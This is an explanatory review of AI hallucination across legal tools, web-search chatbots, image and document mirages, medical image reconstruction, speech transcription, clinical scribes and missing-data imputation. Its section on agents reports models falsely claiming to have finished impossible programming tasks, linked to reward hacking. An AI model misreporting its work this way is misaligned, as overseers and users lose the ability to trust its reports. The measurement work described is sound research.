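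Westlaw's tool also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the text is complete and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, the false statement stays in the answer without the citation, which would have been the easiest way for a reader to catch the error.

### What web search changes

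The legal tools have changed since 2024, and general chatbots now search the web. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested such models on opening questions from a set of 950 about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. To limit costs, they used only 100 questions from each of the first three subjects. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The researchers prompted the tested models to cite a source for their factual claims, and an automatic judge looked up the sources and read them in full where it could.

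The table gives the percentage of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated. For programming, it instead gives the percentage of responses with at least one invention, such as a software package that does not exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
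| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and reduced it less for GPT-5.2, though the rate rose slightly in two cases. About a third of the legal claims were still hallucinated with search on. Most of the legal questions came from the set by Magesh and colleagues, but the results do not show whether the commercial tools have improved, because Fan and colleagues tested general models and counted individual claims instead of whole answers.

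Search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing false accounts of real ones. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims not supported by the cited source fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

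Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears in many places on the web, while its details appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may therefore have only a title and a short summary, and make up the rest.

Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Hallucination rates rose with each turn on the subjects that required citations, but fell in programming because the follow-up questions narrowed the task.

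These rates are far higher than a typical user would see. Fan and colleagues chose obscure material on purpose, and both companies have released stronger models since. In a small sample of research answers, human graders agreed with 88% of the judge's verdicts about content.

### A wrong total from correct figures

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in October 2026, examined everyday questions instead. Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study by TRT Haber.

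One question asked how many migrants reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. The official figure was 11,884, according to Eastern Eye's *Sharp fall in Channel migrant crossings as government steps up crackdown* (2026). Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out where the number came from:

14,526 (arrivals from 1 January to 1 August) − 2,316 (arrivals in July) = 12,210

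The government had just published the first figure, which also appears in Diario Las Américas' *Más de 2.000 migrantes irregulares cruzan el Canal a Reino Unido*. The subtraction is right, but it removes only July, so the result includes 326 extra people who arrived on 1 August. Both inputs were genuine, so checking each against its source would not have exposed the mistake. A reader would have had to compare the dates the two figures cover.

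Other errors came from old information. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, eight weeks after Andy Burnham took over. Several chatbots gave the weekly asylum payment as £8.86, although the government had raised it to £9.95 in June 2025. Some answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2022 on some days and 2025, the year the women's team won its latest European title, on others.

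Full Fact also found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them daily revealed inconsistencies that a single round would have missed.

A search can also lead a model to a false source. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about rumours its staff were checking and recorded 39 major errors in five months. One Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The company Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to four chatbots and reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers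 with its own AI model, so its verdicts may also contain errors.

### Files and images that never arrive

A model can also describe something it never received. When OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, according to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

When a model fabricates the contents of a document, the cause is often a technical fault. An upload fails, a scanned PDF contains only an image of the text, or a link leads to a login page. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude, explains that the software may pass the empty input to the model without an error message. The model then has the request, perhaps a filename, and its general knowledge of what such documents contain, which is enough to write a plausible summary of a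 quarterly report.

Researchers call the visual version of this a mirage. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of images they were given and images they were not. The models often used clues in the question to choose an answer, then described an image that would justify it. They were significantly more accurate when the test was named, which suggests they had learned its patterns from public data.

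Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model used the material it was given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites a test in which at least one leading model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without the images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that models also answer this way when the image is present. If so, a medical model could score well on a test of scans while relying mostly on the wording of the questions.

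### False details in the question

Sometimes the input itself contains something false. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave several language models patient descriptions containing a planted false detail. The models often elaborated on the detail as if it were real, and the researchers called the models "highly vulnerable" to this kind of attack.

The legal tools made similar mistakes. One question wrongly implied that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct this and added more false information about the case. Yet in the main test by Magesh and colleagues, accuracy was higher on the 22 false-premise questions than on any other type. In one answer, Lexis+ AI explained that a question about a time limit was based on a mistake and cited the updated law.

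Fan and colleagues also found that models can be good at detecting made-up items. They asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some made up and others real but obscure. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. This fits the evidence that recognising a name can trigger an answer, since an obscure painting may appear in the training data, unlike a made-up one.

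The clinical results may differ because of what the user asks about. When a user asks about an invented painting, the unfamiliar name is the whole subject, whereas a false test result in a patient's history appears among familiar symptoms, and the question is usually about diagnosis or treatment. Nothing in that question prompts the model to check whether the test exists.

### Work that an agent reports but did not do

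An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by editing code and running tests. Its final report can include steps that never happened. OpenAI writes that o3's output sometimes contained false claims about its actions or described unfinished tasks as finished.

To measure this, OpenAI gave agents programming tasks they could not complete, for example because they lacked network access or hardware. OpenAI classed 47% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 17% for GPT-5 with reasoning. GPT-5 had a lower rate on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. When OpenAI disabled the web browsing tool or made it return error codes in another test, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. All of these tasks were impossible by design, so the figures do not show how often agents make false reports in ordinary work.

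OpenAI essentially attributes such fabrication to reward hacking. If a grader sees only a model's report that all tests passed, a false report gets the same reward as a true one.

The problem persisted in 2026. In an external test that Hetzscholdt cites, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. The 17% for GPT-5 comes from a different test, so comparing the two figures does not show a regression, although the essay treats it as one.

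False reports of actions are easier to check than most fabrications, because the software that runs an agent can record every command and its result. If an agent reports that the tests passed but the log contains no test run, a reviewer can tell that the report is false without knowing anything about the code.

### Quotations, reading records and training

Requiring a model to quote the passage it used makes misreadings easier to spot. In the Second Life case, the sentence in the judgment begins "Linden announced", so a lawyer who saw it would have noticed that the company was speaking, not the court. Software still has to confirm that the quoted words are in the document, because a model can invent quotations as well as citations. Checking quotations would not have caught the error in Gemini's total for small-boat arrivals, where both figures were correct. An accurate quotation can also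 come from a case that has been overruled.

A quotation rule does little to help users who have no reason to suspect that their file never arrived. Hetzscholdt proposes "ingestion receipts", in which the system reports what it actually read. If a user uploads a 60-page contract and the receipt shows that the software extracted no text, the user knows not to trust the summary. The receipt should come from the software that handles the file, since the model's account of what it read could be another fabrication. A receipt shows only that the text reached the model, which may still misread it.

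Training can teach a model to respond properly when something it needs is missing. GPT-5 fabricates less often than o3, which may be because OpenAI rewarded it for admitting that a task can't be done, but the two models also differ in other ways.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tests this kind of training more directly. Standard training never shows a model how to respond to a blank image, so the model behaves as if it had filled in the image from the question. The researchers also trained models to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. Afterwards, the models no longer answered questions about blank images. They still sometimes answered when given a genuine image of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about, such as another patient's scan. An ingestion receipt would also miss that error unless it identified whose scan the system had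 read.

The training also made the models decline to answer some questions that came with the correct images. A receipt avoids this problem because it leaves the model's answers unchanged when the file arrives intact.

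## How generative models invent detail in speech, images and medical scans

An intact file can still contain too little information to determine the output. A fast medical scan records less than a slower one, and a speech recording may include long pauses. A generative model fills these gaps with whatever its training makes likely. Its output mixes true and invented details because it has some real data to work from, unlike a model that describes an image it never received.

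### Many images fit one measurement

A scanner does not record an image directly. It records measurements, and software calculates the image from them. Leaving out noise, the relation is

y = Ax

where x is the true image as a list of pixel values, A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, and y is the list of measurements. The software knows y and A and has to work back to x, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. With fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the same y.

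Suppose an image has two pixels, 9 and 1, and a scanner measures only their sum, 10. A model that reconstructs the image from this sum will return 5 and 5 if neighbouring pixels in its training images were usually alike. If the 9 was a small tumour, the reconstruction no longer shows it, and checking against the measurement won't reveal the error because 5 and 5 also add up to 10. A model trained on images with strong contrasts could make the opposite mistake and return 9 and 1 for a patient whose pixels are both 5.

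Now suppose the pixel values 9 and 1 are as realistic as 1 and 9. An answer of 5 and 5 is off by 4 on each pixel in either case, while an answer of 9 and 1 is either exactly right or off by 8 on each pixel. No answer can guarantee an error below 4. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. For any reconstruction method, the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the measurement. A better network cannot get below that limit, but more measurements or less noise can lower it.

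### Tumours added and removed to match the training set

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) was an early demonstration of how generative models fill in missing detail from their training data. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show the same tissue in several ways, and translation software predicts one type of scan from another. Cohen, Luck and Honari trained 33 models to turn one type of brain scan, FLAIR, into another, T1. They used three training methods and varied the share of training images with tumours from 0 to 100%.

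CycleGAN, the method most prone to error, learns from unmatched sets of FLAIR and T1 scans. A second network learns to tell generated T1 images from real ones, and the model learns to make them indistinguishable. If no real T1 image in the training set contains a tumour, the second network can identify any image with a tumour as generated, so the model learns to remove tumours. When every T1 training image had a tumour, the model added tumours to healthy brains. A simpler method, which minimised pixel-by-pixel error on matched scans, did best, but it also failed on tumours when its training set had none.

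Cohen and colleagues used synthetic scans and deliberately extreme training sets, and they used a classifier with 80% accuracy in place of a doctor. More recent work still finds that models make more errors on scans that differ from their training data. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, tested a model that sharpens low-resolution computed tomography (CT) scans, cross-sections built from X-rays. The model had learned from smooth-looking scans. Their detector flagged 3.7% of image patches on smooth test scans and 6.5% on sharper ones. One output showed two loops of bowel where there was only one.

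### Lost and invented structures in faster MRI

An MRI scanner measures an image as a set of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Skipping some of them shortens the scan, and a trained network can fill in the missing ones. The image depends more on the training data as the scanner skips more patterns.

Iagaru and colleagues tested whether details can be lost when a brain scan is accelerated eightfold. They took a detail such as a blood vessel or a cyst from one scan, removed the part of it that the accelerated scan would have measured, and blended the rest into another scan. The altered scan looked realistic, but its simulated measurements were almost the same as those of the original. A U-Net, a widely used type of image network, therefore produced nearly the same picture from both, without the added detail. A real cyst like this would also have been missing from the patient's scan.

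A larger mass, by contrast, left a clear trace in the measurements, and removing that trace changed the mass's appearance considerably. A reconstruction that fits the measurements therefore could not have invented the mass. The experiment shows which details can go missing but not how often, because Iagaru and colleagues constructed the altered scans. They also simulated a single receiver coil, whereas clinical scanners combine several, which gives the software more information.

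Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compared accelerated scans with full ones patch by patch. They flagged a patch when its medium-sized details did not match the full scan. The table gives results for 196 patches from four brain scans.

| Data used | Reconstruction method | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Standard formula | 2 (1%) |
| Half | Standard formula | 22 (11%) |
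| One third | Standard formula | 60 (31%) |
| One third | U-Net | 43 (22%) |
| One third | Older method with hand-written rules | 42 (21%) |

The standard formula does not invent anatomy, so some of the flagged patches must contain ordinary distortions. The U-Net's images had fewer flagged patches, but their errors are harder to see because the images look clean. Kc and colleagues, working with a medical officer, found lost folds and thickened grey matter in patches flagged in the U-Net's images.

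Commercial tools also introduce errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction tool for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts (features caused by the imaging process). Most artefacts are not false lesions, though in two patients they could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations showed nothing in those places.

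In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors still reach the right diagnosis from AI-reconstructed scans. Eight radiologists looked for significant cancer in scans of 120 patients, 25 of whom had it. The AUROC was 0.86 with normal scans, 0.82 at threefold acceleration and 0.80 at sixfold. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and was smaller when the radiologists also had the other, unaccelerated scans from the examination. However, a study with 25 cancers can easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

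The radiologists rated the accelerated images as slightly sharper than the normal ones, so they could not have relied on perceived quality to notice a decline. The threefold setting is also a mild test for invented detail, because it dropped only repeat measurements. Dropping these makes the data noisier, but every part of the image is still measured.

Some reconstruction methods reduce false findings. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three radiologists marked a total of 244 false lesions on images from a newer network and 332 on images from a standard one. Both sets of images came from neural networks, so the comparison does not show how either would do against a conventional scan.

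### Checking a reconstructed image

One check recalculates the measurements from the finished image and compares them with the real ones. In the two-pixel example, it would catch an answer of 6 and 5, which add up to 11 instead of 10, but it would miss a wrong answer of 5 and 5. Reconstructions by Iagaru and colleagues passed this check even when they lacked a detail that was present in the image used as the truth.

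Another check is to generate several reconstructions from the same measurement, which some generative models can do. If one reconstruction gives two values as 9 and 1 and the next gives them as 1 and 9, the disagreement shows that the measurement does not determine the values. If the training data pull every reconstruction towards 5 and 5, the reconstructions agree and the error stays hidden. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such agreement can make an invented feature look like a confident finding.

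A third approach maps the parts of an image that the measurements leave open. In the example, the measurement fixes the sum of the pixels but not the difference between them. The map shows where the model relied on its training, but not whether the result is wrong. To locate actual errors, the method needs the true image and also a detailed mathematical description of the scanner, which developers often lack. Kc and colleagues found that one such map missed a distorted brain fold, and that both the map and their own detector missed other errors.

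Pasting details into a scan, as Iagaru and colleagues did, can also serve as a check. A radiologist could use it to test whether a particular cyst might be present without changing the measurements. But the method tests only for details someone thinks to check, and it requires a known, linear model of how the scanner produces its measurements.

Comparing patches with a full scan finds errors more directly, but a patient who has a fast scan usually has no full one, so the method is more useful for testing a product before use. Scores that average over the whole image are less suitable, even for testing. One common similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, was only 0.025 lower for the U-Net than for the nearly complete scan, because most of the U-Net's image was right.

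### Invented speech

Speech recognition has a similar weakness. OpenAI's Whisper predicts a transcript token by token from the audio and the text so far. During a pause, the audio contains little information about what comes next, but the model can still continue the text fluently with words that nobody spoke.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested the version of Whisper available in spring 2023 on 13,140 short segments of interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were controls. The researchers ran each segment twice and looked for cases where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the human transcript. They then checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that are identical in both runs.

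The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The aphasia group's segments contained no detectable speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, education and other factors, more silence predicted more invented text, and the estimate implies that going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds by about 28%. Silence therefore explains part of the difference between the groups, but segments with more words also had higher odds.

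Of the invented passages, 38% contained something potentially harmful:

- **Violence, sexual content or stereotypes (19%):** after a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added a blood-soaked stroller.
- **False associations (13%):** these included made-up names, family relationships and illnesses.
- **False authority (8%):** Whisper added web addresses and sign-offs such as "Thank you for watching!"

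In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for 12 of the 187 audio segments where it had done so before. Koenecke and colleagues tested five competing services on the same segments, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors.

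Later work contradicts that conclusion. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of human-labelled errors in recordings of company earnings calls, records hallucinations in all seven modern systems it covers. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for a system trained to recognise uncertain audio.

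Estimates of how often Whisper large-v3 invents text for audio without speech vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40%, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 87%. The type and length of the sounds affect the result. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.4% from real interviews, because any text counts as an error when nobody is speaking.

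Developers can considerably reduce Whisper's hallucinations. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity and cut the hallucination rate they measured from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. A model trained to output nothing when no one is speaking could also start to omit real speech, so developers need to test for both errors. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so fixing Whisper alone may not be enough.

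Software can instead check the finished transcript, using a voice detector to find stretches without speech and flagging any words transcribed there. This method misses words invented while someone is talking. It may also flag real words from people with weak voices, since the detector that Koenecke and colleagues used counted very faint speech as silence.

Another filter searches for phrases that Whisper often invents, which Barański and colleagues collected in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). It misses invented phrases that are not in the collection, and it may delete a "thank you" that the speaker actually said. Current detection methods work best on artificial tests with noise or silence, and still perform poorly on the natural speech in HALAS.

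### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *For the record*, a 2026 review, separates this into two steps. The software first transcribes the conversation, then selects what to include in the note and how to phrase it. The second step can make the note false even when the transcript is perfect.

The largest manual evaluation of the writing step, by Asgari and colleagues, covered 12,999 sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47% were hallucinated, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, ten notes of 20 sentences each would contain about three hallucinated sentences, about one of which could affect care. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial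 Intelligence Scribes* also found omissions in all six products it compared.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff surveyed had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those had seen them frequently. The invented details included basic safety information, such as medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed.

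*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe that also used video made 46 errors in 2,160 items from simulated medication histories. It recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. That is more dangerous than a blank entry, which might prompt someone to ask about allergies.

Hospitals rely mainly on doctors to catch these errors before signing the note. This makes error rates in routine use hard to measure, because the doctor who missed an error is often the one expected to report it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes but rated only 356 of them for errors. The safety results in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also come from clinicians' audits of their own notes, so they leave out errors the clinicians did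 not notice.

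## How decision-support systems fill in missing data

Most clinical risk formulas cannot run until every input has a value, so the software fills each gap with an estimate, a step known as imputation. An estimate that works for the usual reason a value is missing can be badly wrong if values start going missing for a different reason once the system is in use.

### Three ways data can be missing

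Statisticians classify missing values by what affects the chance that they are missing. A value is missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a technician forgets to record a result. The confusingly named "missing at random" means that the chance of a gap depends only on information in the record. Suppose doctors test lactate in most patients with a fast heart rate and in few others, and nothing else affects their choice. Tested and untested patients with the same heart rate will then have similar lactate levels, so software can estimate a missing level from the heart rate.

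A value is "missing not at random" if the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who does not order a lactate test because they expect a normal result. No one can tell from the record alone whether a value is missing for this kind of reason, because checking would require the missing value.

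The classification can also change between building a model and using it. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) considers gaps that depend on the outcome, as when patients who go on to die are more likely to have had a test. Developers working with old records know who died and can allow for it, so the values are missing at random. When the model is used on a new patient, the outcome isn't known yet, so the same gaps are missing not at random.

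Gaps in hospital records are often informative, meaning that the absence of a value helps predict the outcome. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,039 admissions to the general wards of a Korean hospital. Lactate was missing for 7% of the patients who died, had a cardiac arrest or needed unplanned intensive care, compared with 83% of the rest. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) cites a finding that for many common laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did.

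### What goes into the gap

| Method | What it does with a missing value | What it needs for a new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or normal value | Inserts the average of the recorded values, or a textbook normal value | One stored number |
| Last value carried forward | Repeats the patient's previous result | A previous result |
| Regression imputation | Inserts a single estimate based on the patient's other values | A stored equation that does not use the outcome |
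| Multiple imputation | Draws several plausible values at random | Stored imputation models, or the original training data |
| Missingness indicator | Inserts a placeholder and adds an input that marks the value as missing | Testing habits like those in the training data |
| Separate models | Uses a model built without that input | A model for that exact combination of gaps |

Multiple imputation accounts for uncertainty that a single estimate leaves out. In the earlier toy sepsis formula, a patient might have a heart rate of 100 and a missing lactate value that is equally likely to be 1 or 5. A single estimate of 3 gives a risk of 23%. But the risk is 8% if the lactate is 1 and 50% if it is 5, which average to 29%. Running the formula on several draws and averaging the results comes closer to 29%, and the spread between 8% and 50% shows how much the risk estimate depends on the missing test.

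When developers build a model, whether they should use the outcome to help estimate missing inputs depends on the imputation method. With multiple imputation, the standard advice is to use it. Patients who died probably had higher lactate than those who survived, and random draws that ignore this would make lactate look less closely related to death than it is. With regression imputation, developers must leave the outcome out. This method has no randomness, so using the outcome would give every patient who died a higher estimate, and the model would learn an exaggerated link. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) cite a mathematical proof of both rules in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*.

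At the bedside, the outcome to be predicted is still unknown, so the system can't use it to estimate missing inputs. Mi and colleagues describe the standard workaround for multiple imputation, in which the software adds the new patient to the original dataset and reruns the whole procedure. It estimates the outcome, uses that estimate to fill in the missing inputs, and then predicts the outcome from those inputs. This is slow, and the hospital has to store the original patients' data securely. Mi and colleagues prefer regression imputation for models that others will use because it needs only its equations.

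Regression imputation loses little accuracy if developers apply it properly. Sisk and colleagues simulated 864 combinations of conditions, using models with two inputs, one of which had missing values. Regression imputation predicted about as well as multiple imputation when it left out the outcome, but failed badly when it included it. Where the system had to handle missing data in use, both methods gave better-calibrated predictions if developers left the outcome out of the imputation from the start. Multiple imputation then estimated the link between each input and the outcome less accurately, but it filled in missing values the same way for old and new patients.

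Using a separate model for each combination of missing inputs avoids imputation, but the number of models doubles with every input that can be missing. Fifteen inputs allow 32,768 combinations, many of which will have few patients or none. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate models with one neural network that learns which patterns of missing data are similar. The network outperformed conventional methods in simulations and on two sets of British general practice records, and it handled patterns absent from its training data better.

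Some tree-based models, such as version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, accept most blanks without filling them in. Training often sends patients with a blank down whichever branch gives the smaller error. The blank then works much like a missingness indicator, even though the developers didn't add one.

### When the reason for the gap changes

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, doctors test lactate in 200. Those patients average 4, and 30% of them die. The other 800 would average 1.2 if tested, and 5% of them die. That makes 60 deaths among the tested and 40 among the untested, for an overall death rate of 10%.

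Suppose developers build a model using only the tested patients, and it assigns a 30% risk of death to a lactate of 4. If the software then fills in the recorded average of 4 for the 800 untested patients, the model also gives them a 30% risk, which is six times their actual risk. Across all patients, it predicts 300 deaths when the actual number is 100.

If the developers had also filled in a lactate of 4 while building the model, the error would be smaller but affect everyone. If, for simplicity, every tested patient had a lactate of exactly 4, the model would learn from 1,000 patients with identical lactate, 100 of whom died, and would predict a 10% risk of death for each. The predicted total number of deaths would be right, but the predicted risk would be twice the true risk for untested patients and a third of it for tested patients.

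An indicator for "not tested" lets the system separate tested from untested patients, and the system correctly gives the untested patients a risk of 5%. If the laboratory's analyser then breaks, nobody gets a test, and the system gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 5%, although their true average risk is 10%. The error is largest for the 200 patients whose doctors would have ordered a test, because their true risk is 30%.

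| Situation | Method | Risk given to untested patients | Their true average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual testing | Fill in 4, with a model built on tested patients | 30% | 5% |
| Usual testing | Fill in 4 when building and using the model | 10% | 5% |
| Usual testing | Indicator for "not tested" | 5% | 5% |
| Broken analyser | Indicator for "not tested" | 5% | 10% |

Filling in a normal lactate of 1.2 would match the untested patients' average but could still overstate their risk. If a model was built on tested patients, its risk estimate for a lactate of 1.2 comes from people whose doctors were worried enough to order the test.

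Groenwold simulated the same problem with 20,000 patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. The one input, a test result, was missing for half of them, and sicker patients were more likely to have been tested. When testing habits stayed the same, a model with a missing-value indicator had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a model with complete data, because the decision to test carried extra information about the patient. The indicator model overstated the risk by 10 percentage points on average when every patient was tested. When nobody was tested, it gave everyone the same risk, which was about 15 points too low on average.

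Equipment failures, changes in guidelines, and differences in which tests hospitals order can all cause this. The model itself may also change which patients doctors test. Groenwold points out that doctors who learn that cholesterol affects a patient's score may start measuring it in people they would previously have left untested, so a missing value no longer suggests good health. This is more likely with a paper score chart, which lists its inputs, than with software that reads the record in the background.

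Developers can check how much a model relies on which values are missing. In *MIASurviveMTP*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues (2025) built models to predict death after massive blood transfusion and filled in missing numbers with the median. They also tried filling them in with random values that had the same mean and spread as the real ones, because this hides which values were missing. A large drop in accuracy with the random values would suggest that the model may fail where testing habits differ.

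### Keeping the method the same from development to use

Developers often fill in missing data one way when they build a model and another way when it is in use. QRISK3, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, is an example. According to Hong and colleagues, its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the calculator itself replaces a missing value with the average for the patient's age and sex.

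In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) investigated which combinations of methods are safe. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for building a model and another 100,000 for testing it, and varied the share of missing values and the reason for them. They measured how far each model's performance in use fell short of the best possible model's, and whether its test results matched that performance.

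For a system that refuses to run without complete inputs, the best general choice was multiple imputation with the outcome, both for building the model and for testing it. It stopped working when gaps depended on the unseen value. No way of filling the test data then gave a correct estimate of how the model would perform with complete inputs. (The paper labels one of these cases "MCAR", or missing completely at random, but the chance of a gap in it depends on the missing value, so it is missing not at random by the paper's own definition.)

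For a system that accepts missing data, the only generally reliable choice was to fill the gaps by the same method in development, testing and daily use. Errors in the test results came mainly from the testers' method of filling gaps, not the developers'. A hospital testing someone else's model should therefore fill gaps in the test data exactly as its software will fill them on the wards.

Part of this result is true by definition. Tsvetanova and colleagues treated performance on test data filled in by the method planned for use as the performance in use, so testing with that same method could not produce any error in the performance estimate. However, the size of the errors from mismatched methods is a real finding, and so is the loss of performance when developers had built the model with a different method.

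The researchers also analysed 6,600 lung operations in Manchester and Liverpool, after which 204 patients died within 90 days. One lung function measurement was missing for 18% of patients. When testing a model, switching between regression and multiple imputation made little difference, but using average values instead of either changed the results considerably. No variable was missing for more than 20% of patients, so the differences between methods may be larger in other datasets.

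When data are missing, developers also need more patients than the standard formulas for minimum sample size give, because those formulas assume complete records. In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) simulated models with ten inputs and found that with the recommended minimum number of patients, missing data often made the predictions too extreme. In some scenarios, developers needed twice as many patients to match a model built on complete data.

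### Simple methods against statistical ones

Digitale and colleagues compared six methods of handling missing data, using records of 886 children on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive care unit. They first filled in all the gaps so that they would have correct answers to compare with, then deleted values to make 300 datasets that varied in how much data was missing and why. The models predicted whether a child would soon breathe without the ventilator and, separately, the child's blood pressure.

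Carrying the last value forward reproduced the deleted values most accurately and generally gave the best predictions, although its average advantage was only 1.3%. The study design favoured this method, because the researchers had filled many of the original gaps with neighbouring values, but it remained among the best when they looked only at values that staff had measured. The method suits intensive care, where nurses reassess patients at least every four hours, better than general practice, where a patient's last cholesterol result may be years old.

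Digitale and colleagues found that the amount of missing data affected predictions more than the reason it was missing. They kept the reason the same in the training and test data, so they did not examine what happens when it changes. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the lactate example. They also suggest that frequent earlier measurements provide a lot of information about a missing one.

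Filling in the mean reproduced the deleted values less accurately than any other method tested, yet tree-based models that used it predicted successful removal of the ventilator almost as well as the best models did, possibly because a model can learn that the constant value marks a missing measurement. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the filled-in values are close to the true ones.

Sim and colleagues found a larger difference between methods in VC-MAES, an early-warning score that predicts deterioration in the next six hours. When a value is missing, the software uses the last recorded one or, if there is none, a normal value.

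| Inputs to VC-MAES | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All recorded values, with normal values in the gaps | 0.918 |
| Age and vital signs only, with normal values for everything else | 0.896 |
| All recorded values, with random values near the average in the gaps | 0.883 |
| All recorded values, with multiple imputation in the gaps | 0.827 |

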